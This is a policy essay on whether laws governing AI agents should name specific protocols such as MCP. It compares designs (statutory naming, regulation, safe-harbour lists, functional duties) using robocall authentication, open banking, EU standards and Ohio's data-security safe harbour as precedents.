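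The FTC can investigate and sue, but it budgeted for about 1,100 staff in fiscal year 2026, down from roughly 1,300 at the start of 2025. They handle mergers and consumer protection across most of the economy, and few are engineers. Under a February 2025 executive order, the White House also reviews significant rules from independent agencies such as the FTC, which adds time. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including technical specialists. Its main task is to supervise providers of general-purpose models, and its powers to enforce their duties began only in August 2026.

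Bremer's interviews suggest that this shortage is normal. Agencies consistently said they lacked the resources to examine every revision of every standard they cite. If a law named only MCP, a small expert team could review its two versions a year. The work would grow quickly if the law also named A2A, the payment protocols and the login standards they rely on.

Updating a legal reference would take officials less work if they took part in drafting the protocol, because they would understand each new version before it came out. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission takes part in this way with the body that writes business standards for the American gas and electricity industries. Its staff attend the meetings and raise problems early, and the body has changed standards in response. Officials could contribute to MCP in the same way, but they would have no vote on the result unless its leaders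 invited them to join.

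## The case for concrete obligations that can be checked

Supporters of naming a protocol in law argue that a precise duty tells companies what to build, lets a regulator test compliance cheaply, makes different companies' systems work together and is harder to evade. Experience with rules on telephone calls and bank accounts supports the claims about clarity and compatibility better than the claim about evasion.

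### Who works out what the law requires

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis of legal drafting, distinguishes laws by when their content is decided. Lawmakers set a speed limit of 55 miles an hour before anyone drives, while a court applying a ban on excessive speed decides afterward how fast was too fast. Kaplow calls the speed limit a rule and the ban a standard. Engineers use "standard" for documents like X.509, so "general duty" is a clearer name for a law like the ban.

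Specific rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out the right content in advance. General duties cost more to apply, because everyone they bind has to predict what a court will say, and the court has to decide each case afresh. Which is cheaper overall depends largely on how often people face the same question. Writing a rule for conduct that occurs twice a decade would be wasteful, but so would having thousands of companies each pay lawyers to answer the same question.

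Kaplow adds that people are more likely to behave as a law intends if they can find out its meaning cheaply. The draft AI AGENT Act requires an agent to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. A large AI company can pay for a legal opinion on what that means when an agent makes a purchase, but a developer with two employees will probably guess.

These invented figures show how the number of companies affects the total cost of each approach. Suppose a law requires small providers to make sure their agents act only with users' permission. If the law sets a general duty, the government spends $200,000 writing it, and each provider spends $15,000 on legal and security advice. The regulator investigates one provider in 20, and each case costs $20,000 because experts have to argue about what was adequate. If the law names a specification, the government spends $3.5 million choosing and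 maintaining the text, and each provider spends $4,000 building to it. The regulator checks one provider in 20 with an automated test that costs $1,000.

| Number of providers | First-year cost of the general duty | First-year cost of the named specification |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.8 million | $3.9 million |
| 1,000 | $16.2 million | $7.6 million |
| 5,000 | $80.2 million | $23.8 million |

The two approaches cost the same at about 276 providers, and the general duty is cheaper below that number. If the specification changed twice a year, as MCP's maintainers plan, and each change cost a provider $3,000, the break-even number would double to about 555. If instead the specification did not change and a trade association's free handbook cut the cost of advice from $15,000 to $5,000, the break-even number would rise to about 1,700.

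The calculation leaves out how well each law protects users. It also assumes that the government picks a suitable specification, which it failed to do with OSI.

### Precision without a named technology

Part of the case for checkable obligations supports precise wording but not naming a technology. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003), a workshop summary, gives the example of plants beside railway tracks. A rule could require that vegetation "does not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", or that it stay "at least three feet away". Both versions let the railway choose between mowing and spraying, but an inspector can check the three-foot version with a tape measure.

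Several workshop participants thought that performance standards, which require results, were probably better than rules that prescribe methods in the vast majority of situations. They and others at the workshop acknowledged there was little evidence for this. Coglianese and Nash searched the academic literature, asked colleagues and posted a request to an international mailing list, but found no systematic study comparing the two. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), Coglianese still described the advantages of performance standards as largely theoretical.

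The workshop did identify conditions that favour prescribing a method. Small companies may prefer clear instructions to the expense of finding their own solution. A regulator may be unable to measure the result, as with nuclear accidents, which are so rare that officials have to rely on computer predictions. Prescription also makes sense when the danger is high and engineers know an existing technology works.

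Agents meet some of these conditions, since many providers are small and nobody can directly measure whether an agent has been loyal to its user. Engineers know that digital signatures and encryption for web traffic work, but they cannot yet say the same of MCP's authorisation rules, which have changed in every version after the first. A lawmaker persuaded by the case for prescription would therefore have better reason to name those older technologies than to name MCP.

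### What happened when Congress named a way to authenticate calls

Robocallers often fake the number that appears on the recipient's phone. To deter this, Congress passed the TRACED Act in December 2019, which requires the Federal Communications Commission to make phone companies use a named framework, STIR/SHAKEN. The IETF wrote the underlying protocols, STIR, which could be implemented in several ways, so a telecoms standards body, ATIS, and an industry association wrote SHAKEN to settle on one.

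The caller's phone company signs each call and grades it. Grade A means the company knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number. Grade B means it knows only the customer, and grade C means it can vouch for neither. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can use the grade when deciding whether to block the call. An industry authority sets the conditions for obtaining a signing certificate. According to its own report, STI-GA (2026), the authority added and removed many companies in 2025 after FCC orders.

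The Act allows a useful comparison because it names STIR/SHAKEN only for networks that run on internet protocol (IP). Older networks cannot carry the signature, so their operators must take "reasonable measures" to introduce an effective system. According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025), operators could comply by upgrading or by showing that they were helping to develop an alternative. Both duties had a deadline of 30 June 2021, but the FCC gave the older networks a continuing extension.

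Signing became normal among the largest carriers. TNS (2025), which sells tools for detecting robocalls, found that 84% of calls between Verizon, AT&T and five other big carriers carried verified signatures in the first half of 2025. Smaller carriers did much worse. TNS reported that the share of signed calls between carriers outside the top group fell by nearly 25% in 2024.

TransNexus, another vendor, counts the calls that reach hundreds of phone companies using its software. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* (2026) reports that only 42.3% arrived with a signature that month. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports a record 54.8%, but five years after the deadline.

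Older networks explain much of the shortfall, because a single old link on a call's route strips out the signature. The FCC cites an estimate that as many as 57.2% of signed calls lose their signatures this way. The estimate is based on the share of all calls that arrived unsigned, including some that were never signed, so the real loss is probably smaller. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, TransNexus suspects that some companies deliberately send calls over old links to hide their identity.

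In April 2025 the FCC proposed to replace the vague duty for older networks. According to the Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*, operators would have two years to upgrade or adopt one of several specified solutions. The comparison favours the named framework, but vague wording may have been the only option for older networks in 2019, when there was no established method for Congress to name.

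### Robocalls after the mandate

The mandate did not visibly reduce the total number of robocalls. YouMail, a call-blocking company, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion in 2021 and about 53 billion in 2024. These totals include lawful calls such as pharmacy reminders, and they might have been higher without STIR/SHAKEN.

There is better evidence that signatures help sort calls. In August 2026 TransNexus classified 1.6% of grade A calls as robocalls, compared with 7.8% of grade C calls. TNS's *Mind the STIR/SHAKEN Gap* (2023) reports that the top seven carriers' share of unwanted robocalls fell from 8% to 2% in a year, and attributes the drop to the framework. Some of those calls may have moved to smaller carriers.

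The grades are also easy to abuse. TransNexus found that the ten companies with the highest proportion of robocalls among their signed calls gave 71% of those calls grade A. Software can check that a signature is genuine, but only the signing company knows whether it investigated the customer, and it earns money from the traffic. TNS says confidence in grade A has fallen. Eight of the comments the FCC requested on the framework blamed older links and five complained of undeserved A grades, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*.

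A separate FCC rule took the opposite approach. It told phone companies to take "reasonable and effective steps" to make sure that companies passing them calls were not sending large volumes of illegal ones. The FCC left the methods open so that companies could find the best ones. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor, Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) concludes that some companies skip even basic checks because they want the business. It cites one analysis in which 45 carriers accounted for 90% of the problem calls, so the main sources were not hard to identify.

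The FCC now proposes a minimum list of checks. Phone companies would have to collect and verify details such as another company's owners and physical address, review its compliance record, monitor its traffic and act on warning signs. The general duty would remain in a stricter form, so that companies could not limit themselves to the list while criminals changed tactics.

That proposal is probably the strongest support for precise duties in this case. The regulator had deliberately chosen flexibility, and after watching how companies used it, decided to specify a minimum. But the list specifies human checks, which no protocol would supply. Naming STIR/SHAKEN got signatures onto calls where the network could carry them, and companies that wanted to evade the law then did so through the attestation grade or the call's route.

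The FCC's rules also let companies use later versions of the ATIS standards by requiring compliance "at a minimum" with the versions in force on a set date. This approach would be harder to apply to MCP if later versions of the protocol dropped features that the minimum version required.

### One bank interface or several

Open banking lets customers authorise another company's app to read their account or make payments from it. The app connects through a programming interface, and the customer can later withdraw permission, so this closely resembles an agent connecting to a shop. Britain and the EU both required banks to provide this access in the late 2010s but made different choices about the format.

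In 2017 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ordered the nine largest banks to fund a new body that would write a common interface standard, and to use that standard. The order did not pick an existing protocol. The body launched its standard in January 2018 and has since published new versions, so the format could change without a new law.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive and its technical rules, which applied from September 2019, required banks to provide an interface and set security and access requirements, but left the format to industry groups. The Berlin Group's format became the most widely used, while France had STET and Poland had PolishAPI. The Berlin Group's format allows several ways to log a customer in, so connecting to two banks that follow it can still require different code.

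A common format can save a lot of work. If 20 apps each connect to 30 banks that all have different interfaces, developers have to build and maintain 600 connections. With one format, each app and each bank implements it once, for a total of 50 implementations plus some testing. In practice, many European developers pay an intermediary that maintains connections to thousands of banks and offers them through a single interface. Fragmentation did not prevent open banking in the EU, but it added an expense and made developers depend on intermediaries.

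In July 2025 Britain's implementation body counted 15 million active users. The EU has no matching official count, and commercial estimates define users differently, so the gap in uptake is hard to measure. The common format also cannot explain all of the British growth, because a few large banks hold most British accounts, and the implementation body supervised them closely and published figures on how reliably their interfaces worked.

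The costs are also hard to compare. The European Commission estimated in 2023 that EU banks had spent about €2.2 billion on building their interfaces. They would have had to spend much of that even with a single format, and the British project covered far fewer banks.

When the Commission proposed new payment rules in June 2023, it considered a compulsory EU-wide format but rejected it, judging the benefits too uncertain to justify the cost. Banks had already paid for their interfaces and would have had to rebuild them. The market was also settling on a small number of formats, and intermediaries hid many of the remaining differences from developers. The Commission instead proposed stricter performance requirements, a list of forbidden obstacles, and a dashboard where customers could see and withdraw their permissions.

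The Commission's reasoning depended heavily on timing. Britain could impose a common format relatively cheaply because banks had not built anything yet, but doing the same in the EU five years later would have been expensive. Most developers already use MCP to connect agents to tools, so a law naming it would add little compatibility. Agent identity has no settled format yet, so naming one would bring more benefit, but the government would also know less about which format works best. Britain reduced the risk of choosing a poor format by ordering companies to agree on one and maintain it.

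### Passing the test and failing the user

Britain's first bank interfaces could follow the technical standard and still frustrate customers, some of whom gave up when banks added unnecessary screens before the final approval. In September 2018 the implementation body responded with customer experience guidelines, which included steps that banks should leave out. The EU had similar trouble, and in June 2020 the European Banking Authority listed obstacles such as making customers type in their account number by hand.

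Coglianese collected other examples of this problem. American regulators required child-resistant containers for medicines, and manufacturers made caps that adults also struggled to open. Some adults left the bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators first tested air bags with dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed endangered children and smaller adults. Volkswagen evaded American emissions limits for seven years.

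The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* cites New Zealand's building code, which set requirements for durability and stability but not for keeping out rain. As many as tens of thousands of homes may have rotted as a result.

All of these laws set results and left the method open, so they are not evidence that neutral drafting works better than naming a protocol. Any duty with a fixed test encourages companies to focus on the test. A further weakness of a protocol's conformance test is that it covers only what the protocol's text covers.

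In their June 2026 comparison, Kang and Diponegoro scored five agent protocols on six functions that a group of agents would need to make decisions properly, giving two points for full support and one for partial support. No protocol scored more than two of the 12 possible points, and MCP and A2A scored one each. None had a built-in way to vote, record a minority view or decide when a person should take over.

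Kang and Diponegoro give MCP no credit for letting a server ask for a person's input, because the protocol does not specify when a decision is risky enough to require it. A restaurant's agent could therefore pass every MCP test and never ask the owner about a $5,000 order. An MCP message can carry the owner's $200 limit, but the protocol does not require the recipient to understand or enforce it.

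The low scores partly reflect the choice of questions. Kang and Diponegoro examined decisions by groups of agents, such as five agents judging whether a computer system meets legal requirements, but a single agent ordering saffron does not need to vote. They also scored only what each protocol's text defines, though developers can build more on top. They used a version of MCP that predates the July 2026 release, and they expected extensions to narrow the gap within a year. The study is good evidence that an agent can conform to MCP without being well controlled, but it does not show that MCP fails at what it was designed to do.

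Recording why an agent acted is a harder problem for every protocol. The AI AGENT draft calls for records of what an agent did, but an investigator would often want to know why as well. An agent might have chosen an expensive supplier because it misread the catalogue or because its developer earns a commission. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, writes in Tech Policy Press that reliable records of an agent's reasons are not yet available. A model can write an explanation, but that explanation may not match what caused the action. Goodman adds that investigators may be unable to trace a bad result to any one agent when several interact.

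Goodman does not think this should stop legislators. A law can push developers to create the missing techniques if public bodies can support and check the work. But until the techniques exist, no conformance test can verify compliance with a duty to record true reasons, whichever protocol a law names.

### Why a partial duty may still be better

Supporters of concrete duties can accept all of this and still prefer a narrower duty. Suppose a precise rule addresses 40% of the harm from agents and 90% of providers comply. A general duty addresses all the harm, but only 25% of providers comply, because the rest misunderstand it or expect no one to check. If harm is spread evenly across providers, the precise rule prevents 36% of it and the general duty prevents 25%.

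The result changes if compliance with the general duty rises above 36%, which it might in an industry with a few large companies and an active regulator. It also changes if the precise rule makes providers careless about everything outside it. A partial check can mislead customers, who may be more likely to believe a scam caller if a Grade A rating makes the call appear as "verified". The argument for a partial duty is therefore strongest when the law states plainly what the test covers and does not let providers use a pass to excuse other failures.

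### What tests could establish about agents

To test identity checks, a tester could pose as the restaurant's agent and send a supplier one request with a forged signature, another with an expired certificate and a third with credentials copied from a different company. A supplier that rejects all three has shown that it can tell a genuine credential from these fakes. The test doesn't show whether the business behind a genuine credential is honest. Confidence in its honesty depends on who checked the business before issuing the credential. Phone companies misused grade A at that same step, so a law on agent identity would need separate rules for those checks.

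Some limits on an agent's authority are just as easy to test. A tester can give an agent permission to read stock levels and confirm that the stock system blocks it from changing them. The tester can set a limit of $200 a day, then try one order for $201 and three orders for $80 each. If the payment service enforces the limit, the result does not depend on how the AI model behaves.

Testing whether the agent makes sensible choices within its limits is much less conclusive. If an agent makes no wrong purchases in 1,000 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate in similar conditions is below about 0.3%. Across a million orders, that would allow up to about 3,000 mistakes. The trials would not cover malicious web pages the testers had not imagined, and the testers would have to repeat them whenever the provider changed the model.

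To check a record-keeping requirement, a tester can run a scripted order through dummy suppliers and compare the agent's log with what the suppliers received. The agent fails if its log omits any action. Passing shows that the log was complete for that order, though an agent that sometimes works through an ordinary browser might leave out other actions. The tester can also alter an old entry and check whether the system detects the change. The log will not show the agent's true reasons, but it can include the user's instructions and the web pages the agent read. An investigator could use these to find a hidden instruction on a page or to show that the agent ignored a cheaper offer.

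Revocation is the easiest function to test. The owner withdraws permission while the agent has tasks open with three suppliers, and the tester measures how many seconds each supplier keeps accepting the agent's requests. The tester can then compare each time with a legal limit, whatever protocol carried the instruction.

Such a test would catch a common weakness in access tokens. Some servers check only that a token has a valid signature and has not expired. If the token lasts an hour, the server may keep accepting it for up to an hour after the owner has cancelled it. A limit on how long cancellation can take would force the operator to issue shorter-lived tokens or check a list of cancelled ones.

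The time limit would have to bind the suppliers as well as the agent's provider. The suppliers also have to recognise the cancellation message, so a law on revocation might need both a measurable result and a shared format for that message.

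## Legal designs that combine a general duty with named protocols

A law can require a shared format for functions such as revocation without specifying it in the statute. Lawmakers have dealt with similar problems by putting a general duty in the statute and naming the technical method somewhere easier to change. The main models are Europe's harmonised standards, American safe harbours for data security, and official lists of accepted methods.

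### The European method since 1985

Until the mid-1980s the European Community wrote technical detail into its product laws, and member states usually had to agree on it unanimously. The *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* introduced the method the EU still uses. According to SESEC's *Standards & Legislation in Europe*, a guide from a project that explains European standards in China, legislators set only the essential requirements, preferably in terms of performance or function. Standards bodies write the technical detail, and companies choose whether to follow it. If they do, authorities must presume their products meet the law.

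The AI Act uses this presumption of conformity for high-risk systems. It works in four steps:

1. The European Commission asks the standards bodies for a standard and specifies which legal requirements it should cover.
2. The bodies draft and approve the standard.
3. The Commission assesses it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. From then on, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

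A presumption assigns the burden of proof. An inspector who doubts a system built to the standard must show where it falls short. A provider may use another method but must show that it works.

Under *Article 40* of the AI Act, the presumption of conformity applies only "to the extent that those standards cover" the requirements. Each standard will therefore include an annex that matches the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Suppose a restaurant group uses an agent to screen cooks' job applications, and the only finished standard covers logging. The agent's provider gets the presumption for its logs, but still has to prove in some other way that a manager can stop the agent. The common specifications that the Commission can write as a fallback carry the same presumption under *Article 41*.

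### Objections to the European method

The main problem is that standards take too long to develop. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation, which it estimates would cut the average development time from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Even four years would be far too slow for MCP. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products, entered into force in December 2024, and the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first standard supporting the Act to 18 November 2026.

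Switching to a new standard can also be slow. The Commission gave medical device makers five years to adapt to new standards, according to RAPS's *Commission gives medtech companies 5 years to adapt to symbols standard*. Five years may suit printed labels, but a flaw in an agent protocol would need to be fixed within weeks.

The October proposal would particularly help with agent protocols, because they come from outside the European standards bodies. It would let the Commission use outside technical specifications more, under safeguards, and would let interim documents support a claim of conformity before the full standard is ready. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, and notes that the current system has adapted poorly to fast-moving software. Parliament and the Council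 have yet to agree to any part of the proposal.

Small companies complain that they have too little influence over the standards. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which two other business groups co-signed, calls for stronger representation. The proposal would require standards bodies to involve small companies, academics and civil society. But a two-person agent developer that cannot spare anyone to attend meetings for four years would gain little from a committee seat.

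A presumption can also protect a company whose method has stopped being safe. EU law has useful safeguards against this. Under the article on *Formal objections to harmonised standards*, a member state or the European Parliament can challenge a standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its reference. Article 82 of the AI Act also lets authorities order changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. Customers and companies cannot file a formal objection themselves, so they would first have to persuade a government to act.

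Finally, a voluntary method can become compulsory in practice. Slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards, conformity assessment, certificates, registration* (2021) state that, under the draft AI Act, providers who do not follow common specifications must justify their alternative. The final Act kept this rule and requires the alternative to be at least equivalent. Small providers will rarely pay to prove equivalence. But a company with a better method can still use it lawfully, which it could not do if the statute required the official one.

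### Ohio's safe harbour for data security

In 2018 Ohio gave companies a legal incentive to maintain good security instead of requiring it. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a company sued by customers after a data breach can defend itself by proving that it had a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. The statute lists six frameworks or families of them, including NIST's cybersecurity framework, the ISO 27000 series and the Critical Security Controls from the Center for Internet Security (CIS). The card industry's security standard counts only when combined with another listed framework. Companies covered by certain federal security laws, such as the one for health data, can rely on those rules instead.

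The defence applies only to tort claims, such as negligence, so it does not protect a company against claims for breach of contract. Ohio also lets the programme vary with the company's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data.

The statute refers to the "current version" of each framework. When the publisher revises one, companies have a year to conform to the new version. Troutman Pepper notes that Connecticut allows six months. The usual objection to such dynamic references is that they let a private body change the law, but it is weaker here because companies don't have to use the frameworks.

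A year's grace makes sense for a framework on managing access or training staff, because such advice seldom becomes dangerous overnight, but it makes much less sense for a protocol with a newly published flaw. Ohio partly addresses this by requiring the programme to protect against "any anticipated threats or hazards". A company that ignored a flaw it knew about would struggle to show that its programme met this requirement, even within the year.

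Ohio's law gives companies with good security a legal defence but does not impose a duty to have it. After hackers breached the state lottery in December 2023, players argued that the defence implied such a duty. In *Gales v. Ohio Lottery Comm* (2025), the Court of Claims of Ohio rejected this because the statute expressly creates no right to sue. A legislature that copied Ohio's list for AI agents without also writing a general duty would leave users with whatever protection ordinary negligence law gave them.

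Other states have varied the model. Wilson Elser's *States Enact Safe Harbor Laws That Provide Affirmative Defenses* describes Iowa's version, which also requires a company to spend at least its "maximum probable loss" on security. In a hypothetical case where a breach had a 5% chance of happening and would cost $2 million, the company would have to spend $100,000. Spending is easy to check, though a company can spend a lot on the wrong things. Tennessee and Nebraska name no framework and protect companies unless they were grossly negligent or worse, according to National Law Review.

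Quinn Emanuel (2025) reports that the governors of Florida and West Virginia vetoed safe-harbour bills in 2024. Florida's governor objected that the bill would encourage companies to do the minimum. That is a fair criticism of any safe harbour that a company can qualify for once and keep without further effort, but it has less force where the company loses protection by ignoring a known danger.

Safe harbours, like common specifications, push companies towards the listed methods. A company that follows a listed framework has a ready-made defence, while one that uses its own method has to persuade a judge with expert witnesses. Insurers and business customers may then demand the listed method as well. Lawmakers intend some of this pressure, and it does little harm if the list offers real choice.

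The lists tend to repeat the same established names. When Texas passed its law for businesses with fewer than 250 employees, CIS's *Texas Becomes Fifth Safe Harbor State* celebrated the inclusion of CIS's own controls and offered interviews about it. CIS earned its place by publishing something useful, but a newcomer would have to persuade one legislature after another. Newcomers would have a better chance if anyone could apply to an agency with published criteria and a deadline for its decisions.

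### An official list with quick removal

A regulator's list can refer to specific protocols and still change quickly, provided that the statute says what an entry does and how the regulator can end it. Neither MCP nor A2A gives a user one standard way to withdraw an agent's authority from every service it is using. The examples below therefore use an invented protocol called Halt, which carries that instruction. An entry might read:

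> Halt, version 1.0, covers notifying a service that a user has withdrawn an agent's authority. This entry expires on 31 December 2028 unless the Agency renews it.

The entry could instead cover a range of versions. "Version 1.0 or later" lets operators adopt improvements at once but also admits later versions with new flaws, while "versions 1.0 to 1.2" admits only versions the regulator has examined. A sensible compromise is to admit each new version automatically but let the regulator exclude it. A wide range also gives services more versions to support, though the law could limit that work by requiring them to support only the newest two.

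An expiry date prompts the regulator to review the entry. If the regulator forgets and a safe harbour lapses, companies lose their presumption of compliance but can go on using the protocol under the general duty. If the only compulsory method lapses, either the duty disappears or nobody can comply with it.

To remove a protocol quickly, a regulator needs the power to act first and hear objections afterwards. The U.S. Senate text of the AI AGENT draft gives platforms a similar power on a small scale. A platform that blocks an agent on security grounds must give its provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days, but can keep the agent blocked meanwhile. The provider can appeal to the FTC, which can overturn an arbitrary decision. A regulator could suspend a protocol version in the same way, but operators would need to be told. The European Commission's *Notification system* already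 offers a feed of updates on European standards. A regulator could go further by publishing its list of agent protocols in a form that agents' software checks every day.

Suspending a version should end the legal advantage of using it without banning it. If the regulator banned Halt 1.0 before a replacement existed, users might have no way to stop their agents, and a flawed stop button is usually better than none. The general duty has to continue in the meantime, or a company could stop protecting users on the day its listed protocol failed.

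### One duty under four designs

Revocation clauses are easy to draft badly. The AI AGENT draft provides that a platform "may revoke or deny access" to an agent once the customer has withdrawn consent, but it does not clearly require the platform to do so. In the clauses below, "operator" means whoever runs the agent, "service" means a company whose system the agent uses, and "the Agency" is the regulator. Each clause binds both operators and services.

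With the version named in a statute:

> When a user withdraws an agent's authority, the operator must use Halt, version 1.0, to notify every service the agent is using. Each service must accept and act on the notice as that version specifies.

With the protocol named in a regulation:

> *Statute:* Operators and services must send, accept and act on a user's withdrawal by the method the Agency prescribes.
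>
> *Regulation:* The method is Halt, version 1.0.

With a safe-harbour list:

> Operators and services must maintain a reliable method of ending an agent's access within 60 seconds after a user withdraws it. The Agency and the courts must presume that a person who uses a listed protocol version for this purpose complies. The presumption ends when the Agency suspends that version, or earlier if the person knows or should know that the version is unsafe.

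With a functional requirement alone:

> Operators and services must maintain a reliable method of ending an agent's access within 60 seconds of a user's withdrawal.

The regulation names a version because American federal agencies can cite only a fixed edition. The safe-harbour clause states the functional requirement in its first sentence, so the list adds certainty without changing the duty.

### A flaw on day 0 and a fix on day 30

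On day 0, researchers reveal that Halt 1.0 obliges a service to obey a "correction" message without checking who sent it. A thief with a stolen token can therefore cancel the user's withdrawal and keep using the token. On day 30 the maintainers release Halt 1.1, which closes the hole. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- The legislature takes 540 days from the disclosure to amend the statute.
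- The Agency takes 60 days to issue an emergency rule. If it has to use the ordinary procedure, it starts on day 30 and needs 365 days.
- For the list, the Agency suspends version 1.0 on day 3 and adds version 1.1 on day 37.
- Companies need 14 days to install version 1.1 and start as soon as it appears, so they are ready on day 44.
- Running both versions does not help, because the thief can still send the forged message through the old one.

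| Design | Who must act before companies can drop 1.0 | First day the law permits the fix alone | First day a prompt company is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version named in a statute | The legislature | 540 | 540 |
| Protocol named in a regulation | The Agency, by a new rule | 60, or 395 by the ordinary procedure | 60, or 395 |
| Safe-harbour list | Nobody, though the presumption returns only on day 37 | 30 | 44 |
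| Functional requirement alone | Nobody | 30 | 44 |

The statute's date depends most on how quickly we assume the legislature acts. If the legislature passed an urgent amendment by day 60, the statute would do as well as the emergency rule.

Suppose the restaurant's owner discovers on day 20 that someone has copied the agent's token. The owner withdraws the agent's authority, but the thief cancels the withdrawal and orders $5,000 of saffron for delivery to another address. The owner sues both the operator and the supplier.

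Under the statute, the court would first ask whether the operator sent the notice through Halt 1.0 and whether the supplier handled it as the protocol required. Both complied, so neither broke the clause. The owner could still claim negligence, because American courts generally treat compliance with a statute as evidence of care, not conclusive proof. The court would then ask whether the operator could have added a safeguard without departing from Halt, for example by cancelling the stolen token directly. If so, the operator might lose despite having obeyed the statute. A supplier that had refused all correction messages would have protected the owner, but would have had to defend breaking the protocol's rules.

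Under the regulation, the questions on day 20 would be the same. The Agency could announce within days that it will not fine companies for refusing correction messages, but the announcement might not protect them from private claims. Once the emergency rule took effect on day 60, the court would ask which version the rule required on the date of the theft. If someone challenged the rule, the court might also have to decide whether the Agency had good cause to skip the comment period.

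Under the safe-harbour list, the presumption ended on day 3. The court would ask whether the operator and the supplier had a reliable method on day 20, given the flaw the Agency had announced. They could have used tokens that last less than a minute, cancelled tokens directly or paused the agents. If the theft had happened on day 2, the owner would have had to show that the companies knew or should have known about the flaw.

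The functional requirement raises the same question about reliability, but no official notice sets the date when companies should have reacted. Each side would probably hire an expert to argue about it. A careful operator can move to version 1.1 on day 44 without asking anyone, but a careless one might still run version 1.0 on day 100 and point out that many competitors do the same.

The list therefore works best in this example, mainly because the Agency acts quickly. If the Agency took 90 days to suspend version 1.0 and list version 1.1, cautious companies might stay on version 1.0 because only that version had a presumption. The part of the clause about known dangers reduces this risk. The Agency could reduce it further by provisionally listing urgent security fixes on the day they appear.

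Neither the list nor the functional requirement ensures that operators and suppliers switch versions at the same time. From day 44 some operators would send withdrawals in version 1.1, which a supplier still on version 1.0 might not be able to read. The Agency could set a date, say day 60, by which every service must accept the new version. Under the functional requirement alone, nobody would be responsible for choosing that date, although a trade association might do it.

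### When naming a protocol makes sense

The best reason to name a protocol is that separate companies have to use the same one for the duty to work. Cheaper enforcement can be another reason. Four further conditions limit the damage if the choice turns out badly:

- Stability: a version should normally stay current for longer than the regulator takes to replace the reference. MCP does not yet meet this condition.
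- Open control: outsiders should be able to join the work and remove the people who run it, and nobody should charge for using the protocol.
- An available test: it should already exist and cover what the law is trying to protect.
- Quick withdrawal: a public body should be able to end the protocol's legal status within days, and users should have something to fall back on.

If the need for coordination is strong but the protocol is unstable, listing protocols is usually better than mandating one. The law normally doesn't need to name a protocol when there is little need for coordination. The table applies these conditions to the functions that matter for agents.

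| Function | Need for coordination | Stable method | Open control | Available test | Quick withdrawal | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | High | For certificates, but not yet for agents | Yes, for IETF formats | Yes | Yes, by revoking credentials | Listed formats, perhaps one required later |
| Authority | Medium | OAuth more than MCP | Yes for OAuth, limited for MCP | Only for fixed limits | Yes, if the law keeps a general duty | General duty with a list |
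| Records | Low inside a company, higher between companies | Yes for tamper-evidence | No shared format to judge | Yes | Fairly easy for new records | Required property |
| Revocation | High | No | No shared protocol to judge | Yes | Essential | Time limit now, listed format later |
| Payments | High | No, several protocols compete | Mostly companies | For limits and proof of approval | Yes, payment firms can block transactions | Functional requirement |

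Identity comes closest to meeting all the conditions, and certificate formats have already lasted for decades. But there is no settled way for a credential to describe an agent and the person it acts for. A regulator could list two or three formats and run pilots, as China plans to do with its identity code, before deciding whether to require one.

Protocols for authorising agents differ in age, so the law should treat them differently. OAuth has been in use for more than a decade and is an IETF standard, so a law could reasonably list it. MCP's authorisation rules could be listed too, with a short expiry date, but the evidence does not support making them compulsory. The general duty should also require services to enforce spending limits and other fixed restrictions themselves.

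Companies need a common record format only when an investigator has to combine different companies' records, for example a supplier's and a restaurant's. Requiring companies to be able to export certain fields, such as the time, the action and an order number, would meet most of that need. The regulator could list an export format once one exists.

Revocation has the best test, though its method is the least settled. A legislature could immediately set the time limit for operators and services and let them choose their own methods at first. But revocations must also reach services the operator has never dealt with, so this is the strongest case for giving an agency power to list a format, and to require one if companies have not agreed on their own by a set date.

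For payments, Visa, Mastercard and Stripe each have their own protocol for agents, alongside AP2, and a legislature has little basis for choosing among them. It could avoid the choice by following EU payment law, which since 2019 has generally required banks to check at least two of three things before an electronic payment: something the payer knows, something the payer has, and something the payer is, such as a fingerprint. The rule names no product, and banks have met it with phone apps, card readers and text messages. An equivalent rule for agents could require proof that the user approved the purchase or a spending limit covering it.
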